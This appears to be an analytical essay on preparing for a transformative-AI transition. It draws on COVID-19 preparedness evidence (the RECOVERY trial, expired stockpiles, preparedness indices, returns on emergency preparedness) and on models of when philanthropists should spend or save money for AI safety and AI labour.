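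The government probably needs a legal right to information first. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, says he cannot know whether the July incident was unprecedented, because companies still report such incidents voluntarily. He wants to make reporting mandatory. Congress could do that without predicting the next technology or deciding what investigators should conclude. The law would need safeguards against misuse. The government would also need people able to read the reports, and it could start hiring them before the law passes.

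## What happened to preparations when past emergencies came?

Staff hired before a law passes may wait years to do the work they were hired for, and a stockpile of masks may go unused for much longer. COVID-19 is the best recent test of whether preparations last that long, because governments had spent nearly two decades preparing for a pandemic and then had to use what they had within weeks.

### The RECOVERY trial

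In June 2020, a British trial called RECOVERY identified the first drug proven to reduce deaths from COVID-19. Researchers led from Oxford randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several existing drugs. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* (Knowlson and Torgerson, 2020) reports that the trial began enrolling patients nine days after the researchers submitted their plan. Within 81 days, it had 11,303 patients at 175 hospitals.

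The successful drug was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. It cut deaths within 28 days from 41.4% to 29.1% among patients on ventilators, and from 26.2% to 22.0% among those who needed only oxygen. Patients who needed neither did not benefit. The trial also found that hydroxychloroquine, which the American regulator had authorised for emergency use, did not save lives.

Planning the RECOVERY trial took two days, according to *Benefit assessment of digital health applications*, but building the organisation behind it had taken many years. Britain had research networks throughout the National Health Service, largely following a 2006 strategy, and *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* describes how RECOVERY used them across 176 hospital trusts. On 16 March 2020, the government told staff paid by the National Institute for Health Research to put national COVID-19 studies first.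 Regulators and an ethics committee still had to approve the trial. A new priority scheme then got these studies through local checks very quickly, according to *The legacy of the COVID-19 pandemic on critical care research*.

A simple design also helped. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that front-line hospitals had little capacity for research, so the organisers drew on ISIS-2, a 1980s heart attack trial that kept the work of enrolling each patient to a minimum. The world had plenty of researchers and patients in 2020, but few systems that could bring them together in one large trial. American regulators later examined 2,895 treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials around the world and judged that only about 5% were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer.

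Knowlson and Torgerson estimate that the dexamethasone result saved about 260 lives in Britain in the first month, assuming that every hospital acted on it immediately. They also argue that the trial could have been much faster, because hospitals enrolled only about 15% of eligible patients, from 3% at some to 80% at others. They calculate that if hospitals had enrolled half, the result could have come by 9 April and saved 2,880 lives by mid-July.

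But that date is too early. In their scenario the last patients join on 1 April, and the trial measured deaths within 28 days, so the results would not be complete until 29 April. Better enrolment would still have saved weeks, but it could not have shortened the 28-day follow-up.

### Studies kept on standby

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, some British studies produced results too late to influence treatment because researchers first had to apply for money and permission. In 2012, the NIHR therefore paid for a set of studies that researchers would design, get approved and keep dormant until the next pandemic.

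One preparation was a trial of dexamethasone for adults in hospital with severe pandemic flu. The 2020 pandemic was a different disease, but Wei Shen Lim, who had led the trial, helped to run RECOVERY, which tested the same drug on COVID-19 patients. Doctors had separately agreed on a common way to collect records and samples from patients in any outbreak of a new disease. They activated this plan in January 2020, and by 19 April they had data on 20,133 COVID-19 patients at 208 British hospitals.

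A dormant study still takes work to maintain, since somebody has to renew its approvals and replace collaborators who change jobs. REMAP-CAP, an international trial, avoided much of this work by never going dormant. It had been testing treatments for severe pneumonia since 2016, and its plan included a section reserved for a pandemic. It began enrolling COVID-19 patients in March 2020 and later helped show that tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, saves lives.

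### The research behind a two-day vaccine design

Moderna could design its vaccine so quickly because other researchers had already solved the hardest problems. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. By 2017, American researchers studying MERS, a coronavirus disease identified in 2012, had found that two small changes hold the spike in that shape. The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines both used these changes. Both also relied on Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman's finding, published in 2005, that chemically modified RNA causes much less inflammation.

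Comparing COVID-19 with SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, gives one estimate of the time this saved. After scientists sequenced the SARS virus in 2003, American government researchers took about 20 months to begin testing a vaccine in people. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose in March 2020, about two months after China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus. The 18-month difference probably overstates the time saved, because there was much less reason to hurry once the SARS outbreak ended in 2003.

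Comparison with older vaccine technology gives a lower estimate of how much the earlier research helped. The Chinese company Sinopharm made its vaccine by growing the virus and killing it, a method much older than MERS. China approved it for general use at the end of December 2020, weeks after Britain and the United States authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. So even without the research on RNA and spike proteins, the world would probably have had a vaccine by early 2021. It would have been less effective, since Sinopharm's vaccine prevented about 78% of symptomatic cases in its main trial and the RNA vaccines about 95%, although the trials took place in different countries.

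### Masks that expired

After SARS killed 44 people in Canada, the province of Ontario bought about 55 million N95 respirators, which filter out at least 95% of fine particles. Most had expired by 2017, and the province was destroying them. The United States handed out about 85 million from its national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never replaced most of them. In March 2020 it had about 12 million unexpired respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year.

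When Covid-19 arrived, Britain's stockpile, which was planned for flu, had no gowns, although government advisers had recommended in June 2019 that they be added. Many of its respirators had passed their expiry dates, though officials extended some of the dates after tests. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that between February and July 2020 Britain spent £12.5 billion on protective equipment that would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices.

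Buying the right items a year earlier would therefore have cost a fifth as much, but nobody knew in 2010 that the pandemic would come in 2020. Bursts of spending after a crisis fill the warehouses, but maintaining the stock for the next ten years is harder to fund because ministers get little credit for replacing old masks.

### What a stock costs by the time somebody needs it

Let *P* be the price of a stock, *u* the share of that price that its owner spends each year on storage, testing and replacements, *N* the number of years until the emergency, and *q* the chance that the stock still works by then. Leaving out interest, the stock is worth buying if a working one would be worth more in the emergency than

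*P* × (1 + *uN*) / *q*

In this invented example, a stock costs £100 million. Without upkeep, the chance that it works falls by 10% a year. Upkeep costs £6 million a year and limits that fall to 1% a year.

| Years until the emergency | Total spent with upkeep (£m) | Chance it works with upkeep | Value needed with upkeep (£m) | Chance it works without upkeep | Value needed without upkeep (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
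| 3 | 118 | 97% | 122 | 73% | 137 |
| 12 | 172 | 89% | 194 | 28% | 354 |
| 25 | 250 | 78% | 321 | 7% | 1,393 |

If a £100 million stock works when needed and saves its owner five times its price, as the right equipment would have done in Britain in 2020, it is worth £500 million. At that value, a maintained stock is worth buying even if the emergency is 25 years away, but a neglected one is worth buying only if the emergency comes within about 15 years. If there is only an even chance that the emergency ever comes, a stock must be worth twice as much to justify buying it.

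Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred. Upkeep makes little difference to an asset that people will need in three years, but anyone who builds something for the transition should also decide who will pay to maintain it if the transition comes late.

Hospitals can keep a stock fresh by using the oldest items first and replacing them. If they use 20 million respirators a year and each lasts five years, they can maintain a stock of 100 million without wasting any. If the stock is larger, some respirators will expire before hospitals can use them.

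Idle factories can deteriorate too. In 2012, the US government signed a contract with Emergent BioSolutions to keep vaccine production capacity in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. The company had never had to produce vaccine there on the scale that COVID-19 required. When it tried to make two COVID-19 vaccines at once, it contaminated one with material from the other. A congressional investigation found that nearly 400 million doses had to be destroyed because of poor quality control.

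### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then recorded some of the highest death rates among rich countries in the first year of COVID-19, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, closed its borders and had very few deaths.

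According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published attempts to test the Global Health Security Index against the Covid-19 pandemic found that it failed. One early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found that countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths per million up to July 2020, though the correlation was weak (0.31).

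The relationship between countries' preparedness scores and their COVID-19 deaths depends on the date examined. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major European Union countries and Britain at different dates. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths (−0.55). The virus reached some well-connected countries first, which may explain part of the early pattern.

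The comparison also depends on how well countries count their dead. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more completely, which makes them look worse in a simple comparison. An older population also makes a country look worse, because COVID-19 kills far more old people than young ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reports in *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* that a 2023 study allowed for age and for countries' ability to diagnose cases, and found clearly lower death rates in countries with high scores. NTI co-led that study and helps to produce the Index, so it has an interest in the result.

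A country's wealth could still explain both a high score and a low death rate. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries using excess deaths, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict, which doesn't rely on each country's diagnoses. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among advanced economies and emerging economies taken separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant in either group.

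Smaller groups make any link harder to detect, so this result doesn't prove that preparation was useless. Jang and colleagues also used the 2021 edition of the Index, which came out after the pandemic began. Better scores on two of its six parts, early detection and general political and economic risk, were significantly linked to fewer excess deaths in 2021. The risk score is closer to a measure of how well a country works than of how well it has prepared.

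The claim that better-prepared countries did worse probably came from early and incomplete data. But there is little evidence that a country could have saved lives just by raising its score on the Index. The Index measures capacity, and a government with excellent laboratories can still decide too late to use them.

### Returns on disaster relief

Aid agencies have tried to put a monetary value on preparation. The *Return on Investment for Emergency Preparedness Study* (2015), which the Boston Consulting Group carried out for UNICEF and the World Food Programme, examined 49 investments in Chad, Madagascar and Pakistan. For each, it estimated what the agencies would spend on the next emergency with and without the investment, then divided the saving by the investment's cost. It discounted future amounts by 10% a year.

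Two later studies extended the method. The United Nations' *Return on Investment in Emergency Preparedness* (2017) added investments in Myanmar, Niger and Uganda. WFP's *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study* (2026) looked at 19 activities, including some that WFP runs worldwide. It also subtracted yearly upkeep and allowed for assets losing effectiveness over time.

| Study | Investments | Saving per $1 invested | Average time saved |
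|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF/WFP | 49 | $2.10 on average | more than a week |
| United Nations | 84, including the earlier ones | $1.48 median, $2.60 mean | 14 days |
| WFP | 19 | $3.40, weighted average | 25 days |

Returns varied widely around these averages. In the 2015 study, repairing an airstrip at Tissi in Chad cost $680,000 and saved $5.2 million, because aid agencies no longer needed helicopters in the rainy season. Training returned between $1.30 and $18.70 per dollar. Stockpiling goods that agencies could also buy locally usually saved less money than it cost, as did hiring extra permanent staff, but both saved time. WFP found that storing food near likely disasters in Malawi and Cuba returned only $1.30 per dollar but brought help 65 days sooner, which matters more to hungry people than the money saved.

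The $2.60 and $3.40 figures come from different activities, countries and formulas. WFP presents the rise as progress, but it doesn't establish that preparation has become more effective.

These studies probably also overstate the returns. WFP calculates savings from emergencies in which staff used the investment, and asks experts what would have happened without it. In Nepal, for example, WFP compared its response to an earthquake with an imagined response without its storage and dispatch centres. WFP chose which activities to study partly by whether data were available, which tends to exclude assets that nobody has needed yet. Suppose ten countries each spend $1 million on preparation, and disasters in three of them produce savings of $3 million each. The average return is $3 per dollar in those three countries but only 90 cents across all ten.

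WFP partly corrects for this by multiplying the saving per disaster by how often severe disasters struck the country over the previous 25 years. That accounts for how rare disasters are, but not for assets that would have failed or been the wrong kind. WFP also leaves out war, and thinks its estimates are too low as a result. Every investment whose savings it measured in money saved more than it cost.

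The 2015 study assumes that a disaster with a 10% chance each year will arrive after five years. If disasters strike at random, the average wait is ten years, and there is a 35% chance that none arrives in the ten years the model covers. This makes little difference in Chad, where UNICEF/WFP expected the next relevant emergency within a year, and they also checked their results with simulations. The assumption matters more for rare events, and would seriously overstate the value of preparing for something that happens once.

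The study does show how expiry affects returns. Emergency biscuits in Chad returned $1.60 per dollar spent if the emergency came when expected. If it came later, they still returned more than they cost, provided staff could use the older biscuits in ordinary programmes such as school meals and replace them. If staff could not do this, the investment lost money once the biscuits expired.

### Use in ordinary times

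Many of the preparations that worked were already in use before the emergency. Hospitals in RECOVERY's network had been enrolling patients in other studies for years, and WFP's airstrip and warehouses served everyday operations as well as emergencies. UK Biobank, the health study that had frozen its volunteers' blood, collected monthly blood samples from about 20,000 people in 2020 to study COVID-19, according to *UK biobank*. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* describes scientists with long-term funding who switched to studying the new virus almost at once. A team in Glasgow sequenced the virus from Scotland's first confirmed case within 48 hours.

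Regular use keeps an asset maintained, because people who need it this week will repair it. It also reveals faults while they are still easy to fix and keeps staff in practice. A pathogen detection network that tracks flu every winter is therefore more likely to work in a pandemic than one left idle until an unknown virus appears.

This explanation rests on a handful of cases, and researchers know a lot about RECOVERY because it succeeded. Regular use was not enough by itself, since some hospitals enrolled 3% of patients and others enrolled 80%. It wasn't always necessary either, since the standby plan for collecting patient data worked well. But that plan could cover any new infection, and doctors who treated infectious diseases every day carried it out. Britain's flu stockpile was less adaptable because masks could not be used as gowns.

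An asset in regular use also has less spare capacity. When the NHS research network switched to COVID-19 studies, it stopped setting up most others, and patients with cancer or heart disease may have gone without treatments that those studies would have found.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

In response to the 2020 pandemic, Britain gave priority to 95 COVID-19 projects by moving existing staff and pausing other work, according to *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK*. In an intelligence explosion, AI would add far more research effort than anyone could gain by moving people between projects.

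In 2020, nobody could have repeated the earlier vaccine research on spike proteins and RNA in a few weeks. Advanced AI might do much of the thinking behind such research that quickly, although the laboratory experiments would still take time. The vaccine research is therefore a poor guide to the value of making discoveries before a fast AI transition. The hospital network and the masks are better guides to the value of preparing early, because more thinking would not have produced either of them in March 2020.

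More thinking by AI could even make a trial network more valuable. RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison included 6,425 patients, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, and about 2,100 of them received the drug. If hospitals had enrolled 80% of their patients instead of 15%, RECOVERY would have had about 60,000 patients, enough to test about 26 drugs on the same scale with a shared comparison group. If an AI suggested a thousand promising drugs, nearly all of them would still have to wait for patients, though this would matter less if the AI could also tell which 26 to test first.

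Planners had seen pandemics before and knew roughly what one would require, yet Britain still prepared for the wrong virus. Nobody has been through an AI transition, so a stockpile or rule designed for one particular version of it is more likely to be unsuitable. Unlike a virus, a hostile government with advanced AI could also look for whatever the planners had missed.

Masks made in 2010 would have been just as useful in 2020 if they had stayed in good condition, because the technology had barely changed. During an AI transition, an asset can be in perfect condition and still be obsolete, so the chance *q* in the upkeep formula has to cover both whether the asset still works and whether people still want it. If the maintained stock in the example has an 89% chance of working after 12 years but only a 50% chance that people still want it, the value needed to justify buying it rises from £194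 million to £388 million.

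## Is it better to hold money and buy AI labour later?

Money can be spent on many different things, so it loses little of its usefulness if its owner guesses wrong about the future. A government that spends £100 million on masks may find in 2038 that they have expired or don't suit the emergency it faces. Had it kept the money, it could buy whatever the emergency required, as long as somebody was selling it.

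MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the case for saving in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation about unfinished research. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply an investment by 10 to 100, and should then spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion. By then, AI workers would have removed the hiring problems that make organisations hard to expand. A donor could have AI researchers work on computer security, pandemic defences or neglected theoretical fields such as population ethics.

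### The value of choosing later

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a foundation can afford one of four projects, only one of which will turn out to matter. If it pays for one today, it has a 25% chance of choosing the right one. If it waits two years, by then knows which one matters, and has an 80% chance of still having time to do the work, its chance of success is 80%. The option to wait is therefore worth 55 percentage points.

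That depends on learning a lot in two years. If the foundation can only narrow the four projects to two, waiting gives it a 40% chance. By Ord's argument about nearsightedness, people learn more by waiting when the danger is distant.

### How fast AI labour is getting cheaper

Money also buys more AI labour each year, though estimates of how much more vary widely. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) for models that reach a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. In November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT estimated that the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given level of performance fell only about 5- to 10-fold a year. Their measure accounts for newer models generating far more tokens before answering.

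The price of a finished piece of work can fall more slowly still, because the buyer also pays for failed attempts and for checking. If an AI attempt costs £10, having a person check it costs £40, and half the attempts succeed, each usable result costs £100. Making the attempt ten times cheaper only lowers that to £82. If the success rate also rises to 90%, the cost drops to about £46. Someone saving up to buy AI labour should therefore watch reliability and the cost of checking at least as closely as the price of tokens.

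All these estimates hold the AI's ability fixed. A buyer who always wants the newest model may see no fall in price at all.

### £1 million now or next year

Suppose an hour of AI thinking costs £10 and the price falls tenfold each year. Ignoring interest, £1 million would buy a foundation 100,000 hours today or a million hours next year. If the foundation needs only thinking and the answer can wait a year, it should wait. However, if returns are logarithmic, ten times the hours will bring less than ten times the benefit.

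Now suppose the foundation wants to measure viruses in sewage for two years and needs the results in 30 months. The samplers and laboratory work cost £900,000, and the analysis takes 10,000 hours of AI thinking, which costs £100,000 at today's price. Waiting a year would save £90,000 on the analysis but make the results six months late. The foundation could pay for far more analysis with the same budget by then, but it could no longer collect samples from the winter it had missed.

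The foundation does better if it pays for the measurements now and holds back the £100,000. When the sampling ends two years later, that £100,000 buys a million hours of AI labour, as many as the whole budget would have bought after one year. Even if the price falls only fivefold a year, it buys 250,000 hours, 25 times what the analysis needs. So a funder can build early and also save money for AI labour.

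### Patient and impatient donors

Economists were studying when philanthropists should spend before AI became the main reason to ask. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, begins with a single donor who earns a return *r* on savings. The donor also discounts the future at a rate δ, and the value of extra spending in any year falls at a speed set by γ. The best plan is to spend a constant share of the remaining money each year:

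α = (*r*γ − *r* + δ)/γ

With logarithmic returns, γ is 1 and the share is δ. A donor who discounts the future by 1% a year therefore spends 1% of their money each year, whether investments earn 5% or 50%. Higher returns make saving more rewarding, but they also make the donor richer, which reduces the need to save. These two effects cancel, so the prospect of a tenfold return is a weaker argument for saving than it seems.

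The best plan changes when a second, less patient donor supports the same cause. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient donor pays for everything until her money runs out, and the patient donor spends nothing until then. The impatient donor gains from going first, because she can spend quickly and rely on the patient donor to pay later.

Under Trammell's formula, the patient donor waits about 24 years if budgets are equal, returns are logarithmic and the discount rates are 5% and 1%. The paper does not model an AI transition, but a simple way to add one is to assume a 10% chance each year that money stops being useful. This raises both discount rates by ten percentage points and shortens the wait to just under five years. Even a donor who cares about the distant future may therefore have reason to spend soon if money might stop being useful.

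Patient donors may also face legal limits. American charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell finds that such a rule can harm a patient donor's aims almost as much as confiscation if the donor holds only a small share of a cause's funds. That result assumes a very long horizon, so it matters much less for someone who plans to spend everything within ten years.

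### When to spend on AI safety

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, account for the arrival of AI in their calculation. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk, starting with $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some on safety research and some on influence over how companies develop AI, and invests the rest. The invested money grows by 20% a year at first, falling to 8.5% over ten years.

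Spending has strongly diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the influence budget produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Half of any influence fades in about 2.8 years, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. If *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time *t*, *p*(*t*) is the probability density of its arriving then, and *d* is a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes, the funder chooses the spending path that maximises

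*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e^(−*dt*) d*t*

The table gives approximate average spending from 2022 to 2030 on the best path, as a percentage of the funder's capital per year.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

An earlier AGI date always favours faster spending. A harder problem can favour either faster or slower spending, because returns to spending follow an S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is probably decades away, spending a little early leaves the funder on the flat part of the curve, so it can be better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part. A funder who expects AGI by 2030 doesn't have time to save that much.

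Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should spend at least 5% a year, while the community they studied was spending at most 3%. In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5%, even if AGI comes soon. The advice to spend faster is therefore more certain than the exact percentages.

The model also covers the case where funders get a warning shortly before AGI arrives. Spending 20% of the money during a final year of warning makes the outcome 56% better, by the model's measure, than having no warning. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also raises the best rate of spending beforehand. Keeping a reserve for the final year therefore doesn't justify spending more slowly in earlier years.

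The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". It also handles other people's research poorly, which the two call its biggest weakness. It can represent AI's help with research only roughly, by making research cheaper over time or by raising the returns to spending in the warning period. A funder who expects the price of AI research to fall tenfold a year should probably keep a larger reserve than the table implies.

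The paper's wealth estimate turned out to illustrate the risks of saving. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had $32.3 billion in funds. Of that, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month.

### Can savers expect tenfold returns?

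Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, offers a simpler rule for his own charitable savings. He assumes his money will stop mattering at the singularity and wants to give equal amounts each year until then. If the singularity were certain to come in five years, he would give 20% of his starting wealth a year. If it were certain to come in ten, he would give 10%. If both dates are equally likely, he applies each plan to half the money, which means giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year. With a median date seven years away and a wide spread around it, he would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

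The rule leaves out investment returns, and a commenter objected that funds betting on AI might earn 50–100% a year. The commenter said that AI, robotics, chips and their suppliers make up about 3% of all capital today, and that if they grow to nearly all of it, an investor in those industries would make about 30 times the original stake.

Dickens replied that a few years of exceptional returns are no reason to expect more, because other investors have seen the same results and share prices should already reflect them. Also, even if the industry grew 30-fold, the holdings of today's shareholders could grow much less. Much of the growth would come from new factories and data centres, and the investors who fund them would own a large part of them.

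AI share prices can also fall. *Most donors get risk wrong* reports that semiconductor and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion in July. A donor with everything in one AI company could lose most of a planned gift just before it was needed. However, AI shares should do best if AI advances quickly, which is when the donor would most want the money.

### A larger fortune and a smaller share

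Other donors own AI shares too. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable funding, replied to the podcast in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. It reports that MacAskill's draft estimated a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%.

Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year, supplying half of the year's funding, or wait until the money has grown to $10 billion. By then, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies would be giving $1 trillion a year. If returns are logarithmic, giving now adds *k* ln 2, or 0.69*k*, while waiting adds *k* ln 1.01, or 0.01*k*. Waiting would be as good only if the later year mattered about 70 times as much.

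The trillion is probably too high, because it assumes that donors are waiting to give $100 billion every year, before any growth. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* estimates that shares pledged to philanthropy could be worth well over $100 billion in total once the companies go public. If the owners gave $100 billion over ten years, and that money also grew tenfold, other donors would be giving $100 billion a year. The later year would then need to matter only about seven times as much. It might during an intelligence explosion, so the calculation favours giving now but doesn't settle the question.

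Whether to wait also depends on what the money is for. If a donor wants AI to design a better respirator, ten times the money buys ten times the thinking, however much other people spend. If the donor wants to influence a law, opponents can buy more thinking too, so the donor's influence depends on their share of the total. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence over AI in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much as in 2015. Saving therefore suits research much better than influence. Opportunities for influence can also expire. Manifund gives the example of the American elections, which money saved until afterwards cannot affect.

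The two sides agree more than one would expect from their percentages. Manifund quotes MacAskill as saying that the best use of money will often be to spend it now on whatever lets a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund thinks most ordinary giving already does this, because new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and donors need practice in giving away large sums. MacAskill worries that his argument fails if philanthropy can grow only through a series of real-world lessons that AI cannot speed up.

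### When AI labour is expensive or not for sale

The price of AI labour could stop falling just when savers want to buy it. If software becomes ten times as efficient but demand triples the price of computing power, the price of an hour of AI labour falls only by a factor of 3.3. A company that owns data centres might also earn more by using them to improve its own AI than by renting them out, and a charity would then have to match those earnings to rent computing power.

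An AI company may also refuse to sell its strongest model to some buyers, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. A saver who can buy only a weaker model loses some of the benefit of waiting. Such restrictions matter most for work on dangerous subjects. A team working on pandemic defence may need biological knowledge that a company removes from its public models, and could take months to persuade the company that it is trustworthy. Early contact with AI companies is therefore useful even for somebody who intends to spend nothing yet.

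Saved money could also become useless. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes Zvi Mowshowitz calling the case for saving "bonkers". He expects that by the time donors spend their savings, people will be dead, will have lost control, or will be winning, in which case funding will be plentiful and the best opportunities gone. One commenter there traced the disagreement to MacAskill's view that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality. Anyone who shares that view has more reason to save money to influence which of those futures happens.

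Even if people stay in control, governments may tax large fortunes heavily or take over the AI industry. Savers may also change their minds about giving the money away. MacAskill and Davidson discuss guarding against this by irrevocably giving control of the gift to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. This protects the money's purpose, but a strict constitution reduces some of the option value that made saving attractive.

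### Will capital matter more after human-level AI?

Some people instead expect money to be more powerful than ever. Exceptional ability is hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had far more money to spend, but SpaceX overtook it. Rich buyers often can't recognise the best people, and the best people may not want the job. If AI can do the work, anyone with enough money can rent a thousand copies of the best engineer.

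The same change would weaken people who depend on wages. Strikes would have no force if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and few people could get rich by working. Those who own capital when AI replaces labour might then keep their advantage for a very long time. If a charity spent its whole endowment in 2027, its supporters could later lose the wages they donated from, leaving it no way to build another endowment.

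This is a strong reason not to spend everything, but it assumes that ownership survives. Shareholders rely on courts and governments to enforce their claims, and a government with an automated army would have less need to respect its richest citizens. The argument is also about capital as a whole, which could gain power even while one donor's savings shrink to a tiny fraction of the total.

### Money, computing power and staff

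A foundation worried about the price of computing power could buy some now, but chips lose value as better ones appear. If new chips do twice as much work per pound every two and a half years, a chip bought today is worth about 44% of its price after three years. Owning it beats holding cash only if scarcity has more than doubled the price of computing by then, although renting it out in the meantime would recover some of the cost. A contract that reserves computing power for a future date avoids this loss of value, but in a severe shortage the supplier might pay a penalty rather than honour it. A chip owner would also need a model to run, and could use those that developers have published but not those that companies keep to themselves.

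Staff are harder to keep in reserve, because they must be paid every year and AI companies may hire them away. They may also be the scarcest of the three. Watney expects enough new philanthropy to fund thousands of projects, and thinks the limit will be how many people have the judgement to choose and run them. If he is right, extra money has less effect today than the timing models suggest, which is a reason to save it. The shortage of people would also be a reason to start hiring and training now, because experience takes years to build. AI might eventually supply that judgement too, but a board would still need someone it trusts to tell it when AI can do so.

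Skilled staff also make a reserve of money more useful. If the response window lasts a year and a foundation needs six months to hire people, choose projects and get access to the best models, half the window is gone before it spends anything. Three specialists at £150,000 a year cost £4.5 million over ten years, which is less than 5% of the money of a foundation with £100 million. The specialists could spend those years testing each new model, making small grants and getting to know the people who would receive the large ones.
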